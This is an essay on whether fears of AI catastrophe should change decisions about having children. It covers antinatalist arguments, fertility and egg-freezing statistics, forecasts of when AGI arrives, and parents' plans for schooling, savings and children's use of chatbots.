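AI makes the comparison harder. If a couple wait and all goes well, they may have a child who is safer and richer than one born now would have been during the dangerous years. If catastrophe comes first, they never have that later child. The later child's prospects therefore look good partly because they exclude the worst futures, in which the child is never born. Because the choice now affects how many people live, the principle doesn't settle whether a short life in those futures is better or worse than never being born. It also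 offers little help to people choosing between having a child now and never having one.

### Antinatalism and the ordinary risks of life

Some philosophers, called antinatalists, think it is always or usually wrong to bring people into existence, even without AI. Most people who hesitate to have children because of AI aren't antinatalists, since they would have children if they weren't worried about AI. But they may be relying on part of an antinatalist argument.

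David Benatar, in *Every Conceivable Harm*, defends an argument with four premises:

1. It is bad when someone feels pain.
2. It is good when someone feels pleasure.
3. It is good when there is no pain, even if nobody exists to benefit.
4. A lack of pleasure is bad only if somebody exists to miss it.

Someone who never exists avoids pain, which by the third premise is an advantage. They also miss out on pleasure, but by the fourth premise this is no disadvantage. Never existing therefore has an advantage over existing and no disadvantage to offset it. Benatar concludes that coming into existence is always a harm, however much pain or pleasure the life contains.

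He argues that these premises best explain several common beliefs. Most people accept a duty not to create miserable lives but no duty to create happy ones. They find it odd to have a child for that child's own sake, but not odd to avoid having one because it would suffer. A parent can regret, for a suffering child's sake, having had that child, but nobody can regret, for the sake of a child who never existed, not having had one. And we are sad about people suffering far away, but not about the happy people who might have existed on uninhabited islands.

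Other philosophers accept many of these beliefs but explain them differently. Rivka Weinberg says we have obligations only to people who do or will exist. If we create a miserable child, that child will have a complaint, but if we don't create a happy child, nobody exists to complain. Benatar replies that she considers only what happens when people break the supposed duties to create happy children and to avoid creating miserable ones. When people keep these duties, a happy child exists and benefits, but no miserable child exists to benefit from being spared. Still, looking at breaches seems reasonable, because when we ask whether an act wrongs anyone, we look for the person it would wrong, and a happy child who was never conceived isn't one.

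Thaddeus Metz objects that even if Benatar's four premises are true, we would still need to know how much good and bad a life contains. Benatar answers that the amounts make no difference, because even great pleasures are never an advantage over not existing. His argument therefore can't help anyone decide how much AI should matter. It implies that a happy life of eighty years with a few headaches is also a harm, and a person who would gladly have had children in 1995 doesn't believe that.

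Such a person might believe that a child's future suffering is a reason not to have it, but that its future happiness is no reason to have it. This would answer the parent who counted 20 more good years. Those years wouldn't count in favour of starting the life, but the death would count against it, because by then a real person would have a future to lose. Taken strictly, though, this view rules out having any child, since every life contains some suffering. Anyone who thinks ordinary lives are worth starting must accept that happiness can make up for at least some suffering, and then the question is whether a short life contains enough happiness.

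### Taking a risk on someone else's behalf

In *A Risk-Based Argument for Anti-Natalism*, Chad Vance accepts that most lives are worth living but objects to the gamble of creating one. He imagines a world where everyone dies at 40, and a man named Barry discovers a virus that rewrites people's genes and gives them 80 more years on average. Barry knows that a quarter of the people it infects will suffer something terrible, such as multiple sclerosis or chronic pain, or will become suicidal, or will become murderers or rapists. Because the virus is deteriorating and he has no time to ask permission, he releases it at an airport.

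Vance expects many readers to think Barry acts wrongly, even though most of his victims still gain overall, and argues that parents do much the same. He lists the risks facing a child in the United States, including an 8.5% chance of severe chronic pain, a 12% chance of being raped and a 1.6% chance of suicide. The listed risks add up to 81.2%, but because some people suffer several of them, he estimates a chance of at least 25% that a child's life will be harrowing or tragically short.

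Vance builds on the philosopher Seana Shiffrin, who argued that harming people to give them a bonus is harder to justify than harming them to prevent something worse. Breaking a drowning woman's arm while pulling her out of a river seems fine, but dropping gold bars on poor children from a helicopter and breaking their arms seems wrong, even if it makes them rich. An unconceived child isn't in danger of anything, so he thinks birth is more like the gold. Shiffrin held that having children has a wrongful element, because parents impose serious burdens on someone who hasn't agreed to them, but she didn't go as far as saying it is wrong all things considered.

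Following Shiffrin, Vance says that we can most easily assume someone would consent to a harm when it prevents a greater harm, is minor, is temporary or reversible, and when we can take account of what the person values. An early death in an AI catastrophe meets none of these conditions, so parents could not easily assume that their child would agree to that risk.

He also borrows Benatar's distinction between a life worth living and a life "worth initiating". A child born without legs will probably have a good life, but most people would think badly of a couple who picked an embryo because it would have no legs. Commenters in the LessWrong threads mostly missed this distinction and went straight from claiming that a short life can be good to claiming that it is fine to create one.

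For the same reason, Vance wouldn't accept the nine-year-old's gladness as permission. He cites Elizabeth Harman's example of a woman who becomes pregnant from a rape and comes to love the child. She may prefer the life in which all this happened, but that doesn't make the rape permissible. If children are glad to exist, their parents have good reason to think the children's happiness is real, which was one of Yoreth's doubts, but that doesn't settle whether the parents were entitled to take the risk.

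AI could make Vance's gamble considerably worse. If his 25% is right and is independent of AI, adding a 10% risk of extinction per decade raises the chance of a harrowing life or a death before 18 to about 38%. A 50% risk per decade raises it to about 78%. A reader who accepts the ordinary 25% but not 78% can object to having children because of AI without becoming an antinatalist. The reader would still have to choose a limit, since the argument doesn't provide one.

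The 25% figure is also less certain than it looks. Vance doesn't show how he gets to it from 81.2%. The largest item on his list, a 29% chance of severe domestic violence, covers everything from a single punch to choking, and many people who have suffered some of these things would reject the idea that their parents should never have had them. Barry may also seem guilty for reasons that don't apply to parents, since he gambles with people who already have lives and plans of their own and then drives away.

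A second argument is meant for readers who aren't convinced that having children is wrong. Vance describes a junkyard worker who thinks there is a 25% chance that a child has just climbed into the car he is about to crush. He shouldn't crush it. In general, if we are unsure whether an act is permissible but sure that refraining is, we should refrain. Not having children is never wrong, so on this argument even unconvinced readers should stay childless to be safe.

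But the worker loses almost nothing by leaving a car uncrushed, while someone who wants children can lose a great deal by not having them, as Salamon's account of her own decision suggests. A principle that ignores this loss would forbid many things simply because someone has made a decent case against them. Vance allows people to impose a negligible risk of severe harm for a large benefit, so the size of the risk and the benefit must matter to him too.

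Another of Shiffrin's examples is relevant to Yoreth's question about blame. Someone hides a bomb in a kindergarten, with a timer set for seven years, and nobody can defuse it. Hiding the bomb violates the rights of the children it will kill, even though none of them exists yet. If AI kills a child born in 2027, the people who built the AI are like the bomber, and the parents are like someone who only brought the child to the kindergarten.

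The philosopher David DeGrazia similarly distinguishes exposing children to a risk, as parents do when they let them ride in cars, from causing the harm. Vance replies that some risks are too large to expose children to even if someone else would cause the harm, and that no one should send a daughter to Girl Scouts if one scout in eight were raped there. It seems fair to conclude that parents would bear much less blame than the builders, and that their share would depend on how large they thought the risk was. One person who answered Yoreth made a similar point, saying that it would arguably be the parents' fault for having children while knowing that a catastrophe might happen, but that all parents already know their children might suffer almost anything.

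### A future worse than death

Most of the reassurance in the two threads depends on the end being quick. One commenter on Yoreth's post listed what would have to happen before people had a duty not to have children. AGI would have to arrive in the child's lifetime, be unsafe and unfriendly, and make the world substantially worse for humans. It might also kill everyone, do so violently, or torture them first. The commenter thought each of these later steps needed its own probability, and that the last two were very unlikely, because an AI that wanted humans gone would have every reason to kill them quickly and efficiently and no reason to be cruel. The commenter thought dying this way would feel little different from being hit in the chest by a baseball.

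This reasoning applies to an AI that sets out to kill everyone and can do it all at once. It doesn't apply to a war fought with AI-designed weapons, a slow collapse in which food runs out, or a government that uses AI to stay in power permanently. In the 2023 thread, someone asked the parent of the four-year-old whether enough suffering at the end could outweigh 20 good years. The parent said yes, but had left this possibility out because they knew of arguments for expecting annihilation but none for expecting prolonged misery.

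The questioner suggested that life under a lasting totalitarian state might be worse than no life. Such a state seemed to the questioner less like science fiction than annihilation did, because extremely totalitarian states have already existed and AI would only have to strengthen one. It might torture people at random, as might a badly designed AI. The argument that such a state is plausible is persuasive. But many people under the worst governments of the twentieth century wanted to go on living, and life under a permanent dictatorship could be bad without being worse than no life. AI might make such a government last longer and watch everyone more closely, which would leave a child with fewer ways to escape.

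A commenter on Mowshowitz's advice made the same objection more bluntly, saying that a child could "suffer unimaginably". In *Should you have children?*, Sherrinford asks whether a life could be so bad that Mowshowitz would prefer not to live it. If so, Mowshowitz's preference for a short life over never existing depends on what that life is like.

The worse such a future would be, the less likely it has to be to outweigh the good ones. As a rough illustration, count a good life as +1 and a terrible one as −B, and ignore everything in between. The good and bad balance when the chance of a terrible life is 1 ÷ (1 + B). That chance is about 9% if a terrible life is ten times as bad as a good life is good, about 1% if it is a hundred times as bad, and about 0.1% if it is a thousand times as bad.

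People disagree enormously about B. *Should you have children?* reports that Jacob Falkovich, arguing against Benatar's antinatalism in 2018, said he would accept five minutes of the worst pain imaginable for an hour of the greatest pleasure. For him, then, a minute of that pain is at most twelve times as bad as a minute of that pleasure is good. Others wouldn't accept the pain for any amount of pleasure. Advanced technology could also make both lives last much longer than eighty years, which would increase both the possible benefit and the possible harm. Nobody has a well-founded probability for the terrible future either, so the result of this calculation mostly reflects people's existing fears or hopes.

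One member in the 2023 discussion wanted to avoid the gamble entirely. The member had long combined antinatalism with the hope that technology would greatly improve on the natural human condition, and had written in 2012 that people should at least wait to create lives until they better understood what they could hope for from existence. By 2023, the member expected superintelligence within five years and thought everyone alive was now hostage to how it turned out.

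One can object to births in terrible conditions without showing that being born harms the child. Steinbock and McClamrock (1994), in *When is Birth Unfair to the Child?*, discuss whether it is unfair to children to bring them into the world with serious diseases and disabilities. They find that existence rarely meets the strict conditions for counting as a harm to the child, but argue that having children under extremely adverse conditions can still be wrong because it violates a principle of parental responsibility. A parent can fail in that responsibility even if the child's life is better than nothing, so this argument avoids the non-identity problem that complaints about harm face.

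A 10% or 20% chance of sudden extinction probably doesn't count as an extremely adverse condition by itself. The child would probably have an ordinary childhood, or a better one than its parents had, and they could look after it properly for as long as it lived. Parents who expect famine, by contrast, expect to be unable to feed their child. Vance makes a similar point about Gaza, where he thinks people have stronger reasons not to have children because the children are far more likely to face starvation or violence. Two people with the same p(doom) can therefore have quite different reasons not to have children, if one expects a quick end and the other expects years of hunger or tyranny.

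## Daniel Kokotajlo's second child: when a short timeline argues for waiting

Daniel Kokotajlo told Yoreth he didn't think there was a clear answer. He had once put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 30%, but his estimate had since risen above 70%, and his timelines were now "shorter still". He said this was why he had no second child, and added a crying face. He thought the decision depended largely on whether someone was working to reduce the risk from AI and whether a child would substantially interfere with that work, as he thought one would with his. He later quit OpenAI because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly, and became lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI kills everyone in one of two endings.

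He may have changed his mind. In *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, Kokotajlo told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat (2025) that he still had nightmares sometimes, but that the sun was shining and he had "my wife and my kids and my friends". Later he said he would try to teach his kids wisdom and virtue for their own sake, not just to help them get jobs. The plural "kids" suggests a second child, but he could have been speaking loosely, and he doesn't seem to have said publicly that he reversed his decision.

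The figures he gave in 2022 make a weaker case for waiting than they seem to. If a 70% chance of AGI by 2040 is spread evenly over the roughly eighteen years that remained, it comes to just under 4% a year, or about 12% over the pregnancy and the child's first two years or so. If the couple wait three years and AGI hasn't arrived, the chance over the next three years is about 13%, so having the child then would be slightly riskier.

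Kokotajlo's argument for waiting depended mostly on his timeline being "shorter still", because waiting was justified only if he thought the next few years were more likely to be decisive than the years after them.

In hindsight, the choice looks more evenly balanced than it did at the time. A child conceived in December 2022 would now be three, and the hardest years of parenting would be ending just as the AI Futures Project expects the decisive years to begin. But Kokotajlo left OpenAI and worked on *AI 2027* during those early years, and he might have done less of that with a baby.

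### Hard years first, rewards later

Others in the thread argued more generally about timing. One wrote that the difficulty of parenting comes early, while the rewards start high and keep growing. The commenter advised Yoreth to estimate when the rewards would outweigh the difficulty, and whether there was time to reach that point.

The former Machine Intelligence Research Institute employee who was having a child that year made a similar point, that new parents often live in a way they can keep up for "a year or three" but not for good. The former employee thought this was "a pretty solid argument" against spending the next two years pregnant or with an infant for someone who puts a lot of weight on disaster within that time.

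The burdens of having a child can begin well before the birth, and they fall first on the mother. One pregnant woman in EA said three months of nausea left her unable to work as much and wanting to stay in bed all day. The nausea came back in the third trimester. She was still extremely excited about having a child.

A made-up example shows how short a timeline has to be for the hard early years to outweigh the later benefits. Suppose a child lowers its parents' happiness by one unit a year for three years, counting the pregnancy, and raises it by half a unit a year from then on. The parents break even nine years after conception. If the risk of catastrophe is the same every year, they still gain on average as long as the chance of getting through the first three years is better than two in three. This holds for a risk of up to about 13% a year, or roughly a 74% chance of catastrophe within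 a decade. Few people are that pessimistic, though the limit would be lower for parents who find the early years harder or the later ones less rewarding.

A commenter in *would you have a baby in 2024* reached much the same conclusion without the arithmetic. They thought it could be justifiable not to have children now if you expect them to make you less happy at first and happier later, but only on pretty short timelines. The mother who felt that her baby had been worth it after one month would break even far sooner than the parents in the example.

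The arrival of AGI threatens the parents' happiness only if it goes badly. If AGI arrives when the baby is six months old and all goes well, they still get to enjoy the good years of parenthood, perhaps with more free time. But a safety researcher loses working time to the baby however AGI turns out. Kokotajlo's reason for waiting was mainly about work, so his argument doesn't apply to an accountant who is worried about AGI.

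The person who said the difficulty comes early also guessed that people who are going to have children anyway should have them sooner rather than wait. There would be more time for the rewards to arrive, and rapid changes in AI might demand a lot of attention, which parents can spare more easily when their children are older. Someone who expects the upheaval in 2031 would face it with a three- or four-year-old if they conceived now, but with a baby if they waited three years.

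### Waiting to see what AGI does

The best-known advice to wait came from Mo Gawdat, a former chief business officer of Google X. In June 2023 he appeared on the Diary of CEO episode *Ex-Google Officer Finally Speaks Out On The Dangers Of AI!* Euronews (2023) quotes him as saying that the risks of AI are so bad, on top of all the other threats to humanity, that people who aren't yet parents should "hold off from having kids".

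Gawdat's advice was for everyone, so it has to rest on the child's prospects or the parents' happiness, not on the value of a safety researcher's time. In the remarks Euronews quotes, he doesn't say how long to wait, or what would have to happen before it was safe to stop waiting. A woman who was 36 when she heard the podcast is now 39 or 40, and forecasts of AGI still differ by two decades.

One commenter on Yoreth's post did set a limit. They were cheerful about AI and thought safety research had recently had several breakthroughs, but they worried about climate change. They would have held off on children until it was clear that the world would give up fossil fuels, which they thought depended on fusion power. Four years ago, they suggested giving it "another year or two".

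The EA Forum essay "My kids won't be workers" gives a gentler reason for waiting. Its author, who writes as Yadav, would probably wait to see AGI's effects before having children. Based on the forecasts Yadav used, they would make that decision in their thirties, when they expect to be semi-retired, with machines doing most work.

Yadav wonders less about extinction than about children who never need a job, who spend hours in virtual worlds more alluring than the real one, and whose friends are mostly digital. Yadav asks whether they might one day attend their child's wedding to an AI, and thinks they would have to be supportive. They would welcome some of the changes. Yadav grew up with the Indian education system, in which some teenagers study eighteen hours a day in coaching schools for a single entrance exam, and is happy to imagine AI putting those schools out of business. Yadav's bigger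 worry is that the gains from automation will go mostly to people who own, work at or invest in AI companies.

But the essay contains a good argument against its author's own plan to wait. Yadav doesn't expect the world to become clearer, and thinks new questions will keep coming up. They add that nobody has everything worked out before having a child, and that whether you are comfortable and excited about raising one is "more like a question for the moment". Yadav also expects their children to have good lives by default, at least by today's standards, and doesn't describe any outcome of AGI that would change the decision. So waiting would mostly delay a decision to have children, which is a fairly small drawback for someone in their twenties.

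Waiting reduces the chance of having biological children more when a couple is older. A 34-year-old who commented on Zvi Mowshowitz's advice to worried readers wrote that AI had made having biological children less likely. The couple wouldn't be ready for three years, and the commenter's partner was older, so their chances were already low. They were still considering adoption, which had become more likely. Adoption can keep the option of raising a child open for longer, though many couples find it slow and uncertain.

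### Living as if the future may be ordinary

Mowshowitz's *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (2023) argues against putting life on hold, though he thought that AGI, if people built it reasonably soon, would very likely wipe out everything of value. But he also thought that regulation or a shortage of training data might hold AI back and leave ordinary life much as it was.

His main argument applies to debt and careers as well as children. He sees no good way to get much enjoyment if normal life ends soon by giving up a lot if it continues. Someone who expects the end by 2033 can borrow heavily and spend the money now, but they will have to pay it back if the bank still exists then. If they set money aside in case that happens, they don't really have more to spend. Even the shortest timelines he had seen left enough years for such plans to go wrong. He also thought that living for pleasure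 in the meantime would feel empty after a while.

His answer on having children was a plain yes. He wrote that children give people hope and something to protect, and that they take up less useful time than people fear because nobody can do creative work all day. He would reconsider for people in a unique position to help with AI risk, but could think of very few names, "and yours is not one of them". Kokotajlo might have been on that list, but most people who use his argument wouldn't be.

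One reader compared putting life on hold to shorting the market, or betting that prices will fall. The reader wrote that it's good if you can pull it off, but the same caveats apply. An investor who correctly predicts a crash can still go bankrupt waiting for it. Similarly, a couple who put off having children because they expect AGI soon can run out of fertile years if it arrives ten years later than they expected.

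Money can fix the problem of a borrower who is wrong about the end of the world, but if a couple have a child and are wrong about the world's safety, the child bears the consequences. Mowshowitz's rule works well for the parents' own interests, but it can't justify the risk to the child. For that he relies on his view that a short life is better than none.

Another EA Forum post, "Maybe AI risk shouldn't affect your life plan all that much", bases its case on a lower estimate of the risk. Toby Ord, a philosopher who helped found EA, put the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe this century at about 10%, and said he could easily be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. The post's author divides this by five, because the world is complicated and specific predictions often fail, to get 2%. That falls between an American's lifetime chances of dying in a car crash (about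 1%) and of cancer (about 14%), and is close to the 1.5% chance of dying of an opioid overdose. The author knew people who had died of overdoses, and didn't think that possibility should have stopped their parents from having children.

The post is right that people catch feelings of doom from each other, and that a vague sense of doom is a poor basis for a life plan. Dividing by five is harder to defend, because surprises can also make a forecast too low, and several people who follow AI closely have had to move their dates earlier this year. The comparison with cancer also ignores age, since most people who die of cancer are old, while an AI catastrophe could kill a child. One commenter expected from the title an argument that even a large risk shouldn't change people's plans much, but found an argument that the risk was small. That argument doesn't much help readers who still think the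 risk is 20%.

### What three or five years cost

Someone who replied to Yoreth asked how Yoreth would feel about not having had children if no catastrophe came. It's a good question, because parents who have a child just before a catastrophe may have a terrible few days or months, while a couple who stay childless for fear of one that never comes could regret it for forty years.

A person who decides by imagining future regret, though, will tend to ignore the futures in which everyone dies, including what the child loses in them, because nobody would be left to feel regret. Not everyone without children regrets it, either. This test is most useful for people who already know they want a child, and for them the downside of waiting depends heavily on the woman's age.

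Henri Leridon (2004), in *Can assisted reproduction technology compensate for the natural decline in fertility with age?*, modelled women's chances of conceiving naturally within four years of starting to try and carrying that pregnancy to a live birth. The chances were 91% for women who start at 30, 84% for those who start at 35 and 64% for those who start at 40. In his model, IVF recovers only about half of the births lost by waiting from 30 to 35, and under 30% of those lost by waiting from 35 to 40.

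A couple are sure they want a child if the world is going to be safe. They see a chance q of a catastrophe while they wait, and think the danger will be over afterwards. A full life counts as +1 and a life that ends early as −k. If F is the chance of having a child by trying now, and G the chance after waiting, then trying now is worth F × (1 − q − qk) and waiting is worth G × (1 − q). Waiting is better when k is greater than ((1 − q) ÷ q) × ((F − G) ÷ F). The table gives this threshold for two levels of risk, with straight-line estimates for ages 33 and 38.

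| Woman's age now | Wait | Chance of a child, now and after the wait | k needed if q is 20% | k needed if q is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 years | 91%, 87% | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 30 | 5 years | 91%, 84% | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| 35 | 3 years | 84%, 72% | 0.6 | 2.7 |
| 35 | 5 years | 84%, 64% | 1.0 | 4.5 |

To justify waiting, a 30-year-old who sees a 20% risk only needs to think that a life cut short is somewhat bad, while a 35-year-old planning to wait five years has to think it is about as bad as a full life is good. Anyone who thinks a short, happy childhood is good on the whole, as most of the people who answered Yoreth did, has a negative k and so has no reason to wait for the child's sake at any level of risk in the table.

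The example understates the risk of waiting, because it assumes that three or five years will settle the matter and counts only one child. A woman who was 34 when Yoreth posted is 38 now. In *Realizing a desired family size*, Habbema and colleagues (2015) used a model to estimate that a couple who want two children without IVF have a 75% chance if they start when the woman is 34, and a 50% chance if they start when she is 38.

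Freezing eggs can reduce the risk of waiting. *Predicting the likelihood of live birth for elective oocyte cryopreservation* (Goldman et al., 2017) estimated that 20 mature eggs give a woman a 90% chance of at least one birth if she freezes them at age 34, 75% at age 37 and 37% at age 42. Collecting that many often takes more than one round of treatment. *Fifteen years of autologous oocyte thaw outcomes from a large university-based fertility center* (Druckenmiller Cascante, Blakemore et al., 2022) found lower rates in practice. It followed 543 women who came back to use their eggs, and 39% had a child from them. The figure was 51% among women who had frozen their eggs before age 38, and 70% among those who had also thawed at least 20.

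Suppose the 35-year-old freezes her eggs now, waits five years, tries naturally and uses the frozen eggs only if that fails. If the eggs have a 51% chance of working, her overall chance is about 82%, almost the same as if she had started trying at 35. If they have a 70% chance, her overall chance is 89%. These figures are too high, because some problems that prevent natural conception also make IVF less likely to work. She might also be 44 by the time she uses the eggs, when pregnancy is riskier. Still, for a couple who are determined to wait and can afford the treatment, freezing eggs early probably does more to prevent regret than following the forecasts closely.

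### Which forecasts favour waiting

Waiting makes most sense for someone who is confident that 2027 and 2028 will be decisive and who has important work to do in those years. A couple aged 30 loses very little by waiting two years. If AGI goes well, they can try afterwards, as one parent in the 2023 thread pointed out to people with shortish timelines, and medicine may by then be much better at helping older women conceive. If AGI kills everyone, waiting will have deprived them of only some months with a baby, since they would have lost the decades of family life they had hoped for either way.

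Expecting AGI in the early 2030s favours having a child now. Someone who waits three years will have a newborn in late 2030, possibly at the worst moment for their work. Someone who waits until the danger has passed may be trying to conceive in 2035, when a woman who is 35 today will be 43 or 44.

If AGI is coming around 2050, as the Forecasting Research Institute's experts expect, the couple will learn almost nothing about how it will go by waiting three or five years, and their fertility will still decline. The same is largely true of people who have no idea when AGI will come and spread their guesses evenly over decades, unless they expect to learn a lot soon.

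A forecast can also keep getting later. *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, and a month later Kokotajlo told Douthat that his best guess was more like 2028. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reports that he then pushed back his forecast for AI that can code autonomously. He brought it forward again in April 2026. These revisions were reasonable responses to new evidence, but a couple who had decided to wait until two years after his most recent date would have kept changing their plans. They would do better to agree beforehand on an age at which they will stop waiting, regardless of the forecasts.

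## Julia Wise: raising children who are already here

Parents have to choose schools and decide how much to save now, before the forecasts agree. Julia Wise, who lives in Boston and has three children, wrote about this problem in February 2024 in *Raising children on the eve of AI*. She felt she was living in a "twilight world" that was about to change, and she couldn't tell whether it would get a lot darker or a lot brighter.

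Until then she had mostly thought about AI in terms of doom or no doom. In the version of *Raising children on the eve of AI* on her own blog, she credits the historian Ian Morris and Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI with changing that. Garfinkel had pointed out that even if AI is only as big a change as the industrial revolution, it will greatly alter people's work and home lives. It might also leave most people without real jobs, or make political conflicts worse.

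When Wise pictures her children's lives, she usually sees them going to college and getting jobs, "but with better phones". She finds other futures harder to imagine. AI might kill or incapacitate many people, or there might be more war, pandemics and general chaos. There might be plenty for everyone, perhaps with people living as uploads, human minds that run on computers. Or something might happen that she hasn't thought of.

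Even if change comes no faster than in the industrial revolution, Wise feels a bit as if parents are training their children to be good blacksmiths and shoemakers in 1750, with factories on the way. The families around her still expect good marks to lead to a good college, a career and a nice life. She thinks that path will very probably change a lot during her children's lifetimes.

Wise also sees a flaw in the comparison: parents in 1750 would have been foolish to stop teaching their children a trade, because factories and steam engines took a long time to replace the old kinds of work. A boy who learned shoemaking that year could have made shoes by hand until he died, since machines took over most of the trade only about a century later. Many religious groups have also wrongly believed that the world was about to end. Wise doesn't want to be "a crackpot" whose children are unready for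 a fairly normal life because she was wrong about AI or its timing.

### School, kittens and chatbots

Wise's children go to ordinary school, partly because the pandemic convinced her that they wouldn't be happier at home even if school turned out to be useless. She gave more reasons in a follow-up, *Why we're still doing normal school*, when her oldest child was 11. But she finds it "pretty absurd" that schools are essentially preparing children for 2019. Ideally, hers would have a good tutor, a flexible timetable and plenty of time outdoors.

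But her older children usually want to spend their free time with other children, who are at school. When lessons went online, a teacher asked one daughter's class to draw things they loved, and she drew her classmates as little heads on a screen. Wise and her husband also value their jobs and don't want to give them up. A good tutor would probably cost considerably more than any nanny they have employed. And one of the children dislikes learning activities with her mother much more than similar work from school.

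None of these reasons depends on when AGI arrives, or even on whether the lessons are useful, so ordinary school is a safer choice than it seems to someone who sees it only as job training. The reasons are weaker for a child who is miserable there, and Wise says she would look harder at alternatives if the local school weren't a good fit. They may also be weaker for a sixteen-year-old who spends every evening revising for exams, because revision takes up far more of the child's time and helps only if the future is fairly normal. When Wise wrote, she had no experience of parenting beyond elementary school.

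Outside school, she tries to be "more grasshopper, less ant", after the fable in which the ant stores food for the winter while the grasshopper sings. The family got kittens and travels more, even when the children miss school for it. She also gives the children more hugs and more fun things. She does this because she thinks life might be short, and that even another five or ten years would be well worth having for them.

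These changes are small, and nobody is likely to regret them if life goes on as usual. Parents would be more likely to regret spending the college fund on holidays. If a parent sees a 20% chance that AI kills everyone before a child is old enough to use the fund, the fund's expected value falls by a fifth. That is like losing a little over three years of growth at 7% a year, which might justify a few more holidays but doesn't justify giving up saving.

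Wise ends by quoting C. S. Lewis, who wrote in 1948 that if an atomic bomb was going to destroy everyone, then when it came they should be doing "sensible and human things" such as teaching, bathing the children and playing tennis. She thinks the passage undervalues trying hard to prevent the disaster, but still finds it useful. One reader suspected that many survivors of the bombs dropped on Japan, and many of their children, would call it badly oversimplified. Lewis's advice best suits people who can do little about the danger, and that includes children even if their parents can do more.

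In 2024 Wise was keeping her children away from chatbots. She knew parents who wanted theirs to be "AI-native", but she guessed that the risk of a child "falling into some weird headspace", or falling in love with an AI, outweighed the benefit. She quoted the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who expects that AIs will be able to be cool and intimidating, and that sufficiently superintelligent ones will know people better than any friend or parent. She thought she might not be able to keep her children away from chatbots in a few years, but she wasn't trying to speed that up.

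Other parents set different limits. One wrote that their eight-year-old used ChatGPT as a tutor when he was stuck on maths or English, and loved it. Another kept their children off ChatGPT and image generators, reasoning that a child who gets a sense of achievement from drawing gains nothing by producing a picture in seconds.

These parents are worried about different uses of AI. A tutor that explains fractions helps a child practise, while an image generator does the work for the child. Wise mainly fears a machine that a child treats as a friend. A parent could reasonably allow the tutor and forbid the friend, though the same chatbot may act as both. PBS News' *Helpful or harmful?* (2026) cites Lauren Girouard, a researcher at Harvard and the University of Michigan, who said that children can learn information from technology by preschool age. This makes AI tutoring plausible even for quite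 young children, but it does not address Wise's worry about attachment.

### Parents who expect disaster and parents who expect plenty

Twenty months after the essay, Wise and her family appeared at the start of Wallace's (2025) *New York* magazine feature, *The Techno Optimist's Guide to Future-Proofing Your Child*. Wallace credited her with putting a new kind of parenting anxiety into words and asking something that no bestselling child-rearing guru had asked. The feature covers "doomers and bloomers alike", people who expect AI to bring disaster and people who expect it to bring plenty. According to Wallace, both groups were preparing for what was coming, starting with their children.

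The parents who replied to Wise's essay were similarly divided. Someone thinking of having another child put the chance of AI causing massive job losses at perhaps 30–50%, the chance of it causing a catastrophe that kills millions at 3–6%, and the chance of billions dying at 0.2–0.5%. They wanted children to learn to repair an appliance, build things from wood and patch clothes. They also recommended learning first aid and keeping some food and water at home. They thought that if criminals or hostile governments used AI to attack computer systems, the authorities might shut down the internet for months, and shops that couldn't take payments would close.

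A second parent expected people to stay in control of the world but their labour to become less and less valuable. This parent also planned to teach their children practical skills, and hoped to leave them money and social status. They wondered who would get "the nice beach-house", and feared that society would slide back towards aristocracy, with no one able to rise through effort.

The hopeful parents were preparing their children for a life with few material problems. One, who was writing a book for a six-year-old son, advised treating family life as though utopia had already arrived and teaching children how to be happy and fulfilled and how not to be bored. Another had spent years with his wife arranging their life to have more free time rather than more money. He thought a calm, clear mind was the best thing he could give their six-month-old son, and that it would still be an advantage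 if everyone was uploaded to computers.

The investor Marc Andreessen, one of the best-known optimists about AI, chose to introduce his son to the technology early. *How Marc Andreessen uses ChatGPT to prepare his son* (Mollman, 2023) reported that he was already using the chatbot for this purpose, and quoted him as saying that AI "will have grown up with" his son.

Parents can prepare their children only for a disaster that leaves survivors. Food stores and carpentry are useful in a long power cut but not if everyone dies. Someone almost certain of extinction would have little reason to train a child for anything, and might live much like the hopeful parents, trying to make this year a good one. Wise thinks that in many futures nothing she could teach her children would matter much, or that what would help is too strange to predict. So she plans for the futures in which skills matter and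 she can guess which ones, much as Yoreth had planned only for futures in which AI doesn't kill everyone.

### The last person employable at intellectual work

Yudkowsky's December 2023 post, which prompted martinkunev's thread, suggested that the last person ever employable in intellectual work was born in 2016 or 2020. A child born in 2016 turned ten this year and will be 22 in 2038, while one born in 2020 will be 22 in 2042.

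The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI is close to what he had in mind, since it covers every mainly non-physical occupation. Its experts' figures imply about a 20% chance of such a system by 2039 and, using a straight-line estimate, about 25% by 2042. If those figures are right, both children will probably find office work, at least at first. If the AI Futures Project's dates are right, AI will be better than top experts at nearly everything before either child reaches secondary school, or soon after.

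People may also stay employable for a while after AGI arrives. The institute's definition allows AGI to cost up to five times as much as human labour, and at that price many employers would still hire people. Yudkowsky was writing about whether a child would *ever* be employable, so if a child born in 2021 spent even five years in an office, both of his dates would be too early. Parents are more likely to care whether the work lasts long enough for their child to build a life on it.

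Todd (2025), in *The skills AI will make more valuable (and how to learn them)*, argues that AI lowers the value of the skills it has but raises the value of those it lacks, so average wages will rise before they fall. A child who starts work during the rise could do very well. But average wages can rise while many people lose their jobs, and nobody knows how long the rise would last or whether a particular child would be in their twenties when it happened.

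Choosing a specific job for a small child looks close to hopeless. One person in martinkunev's thread recommended mathematics, programming, machine learning and web development, and doubted that AI would entirely automate programming within 30 years. Eighteen months later, Todd listed real coding tasks among the things AI could already do. The same person also mentioned construction, because robots still couldn't wash dishes reliably. That suggestion has held up better so far, but a toddler won't look for work for nearly two decades.

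In *Why we're still doing normal school*, Wise guesses that if things go well, careers might remain in work where people want a human for aesthetic reasons, such as live music or handmade art, and in physical work that robots can't yet do well enough, such as childcare, nursing or plumbing. But she expects the future to be weird and hard to prepare for. She adds that the survivors of a nuclear war might be hunter-gatherers, or she might be wrong and the world might not change much.

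### Four kinds of advice

Most of the parents Wise quotes care more about character than careers. A friend told her that children shouldn't build too much of their self-image around a career, since careers as we know them may well disappear. One parent just wanted a daughter to be "happy and healthy and curious and learn things". Wise's own list of skills includes planning and carrying out projects, handling conflict, dealing with emotions, telling reliable information from unreliable, and making music or food. She chose these partly by imagining that everyone lives on a basic income and doesn't really need to work. She expects many people would then play a lot of video games, and she wants her children to have other options.

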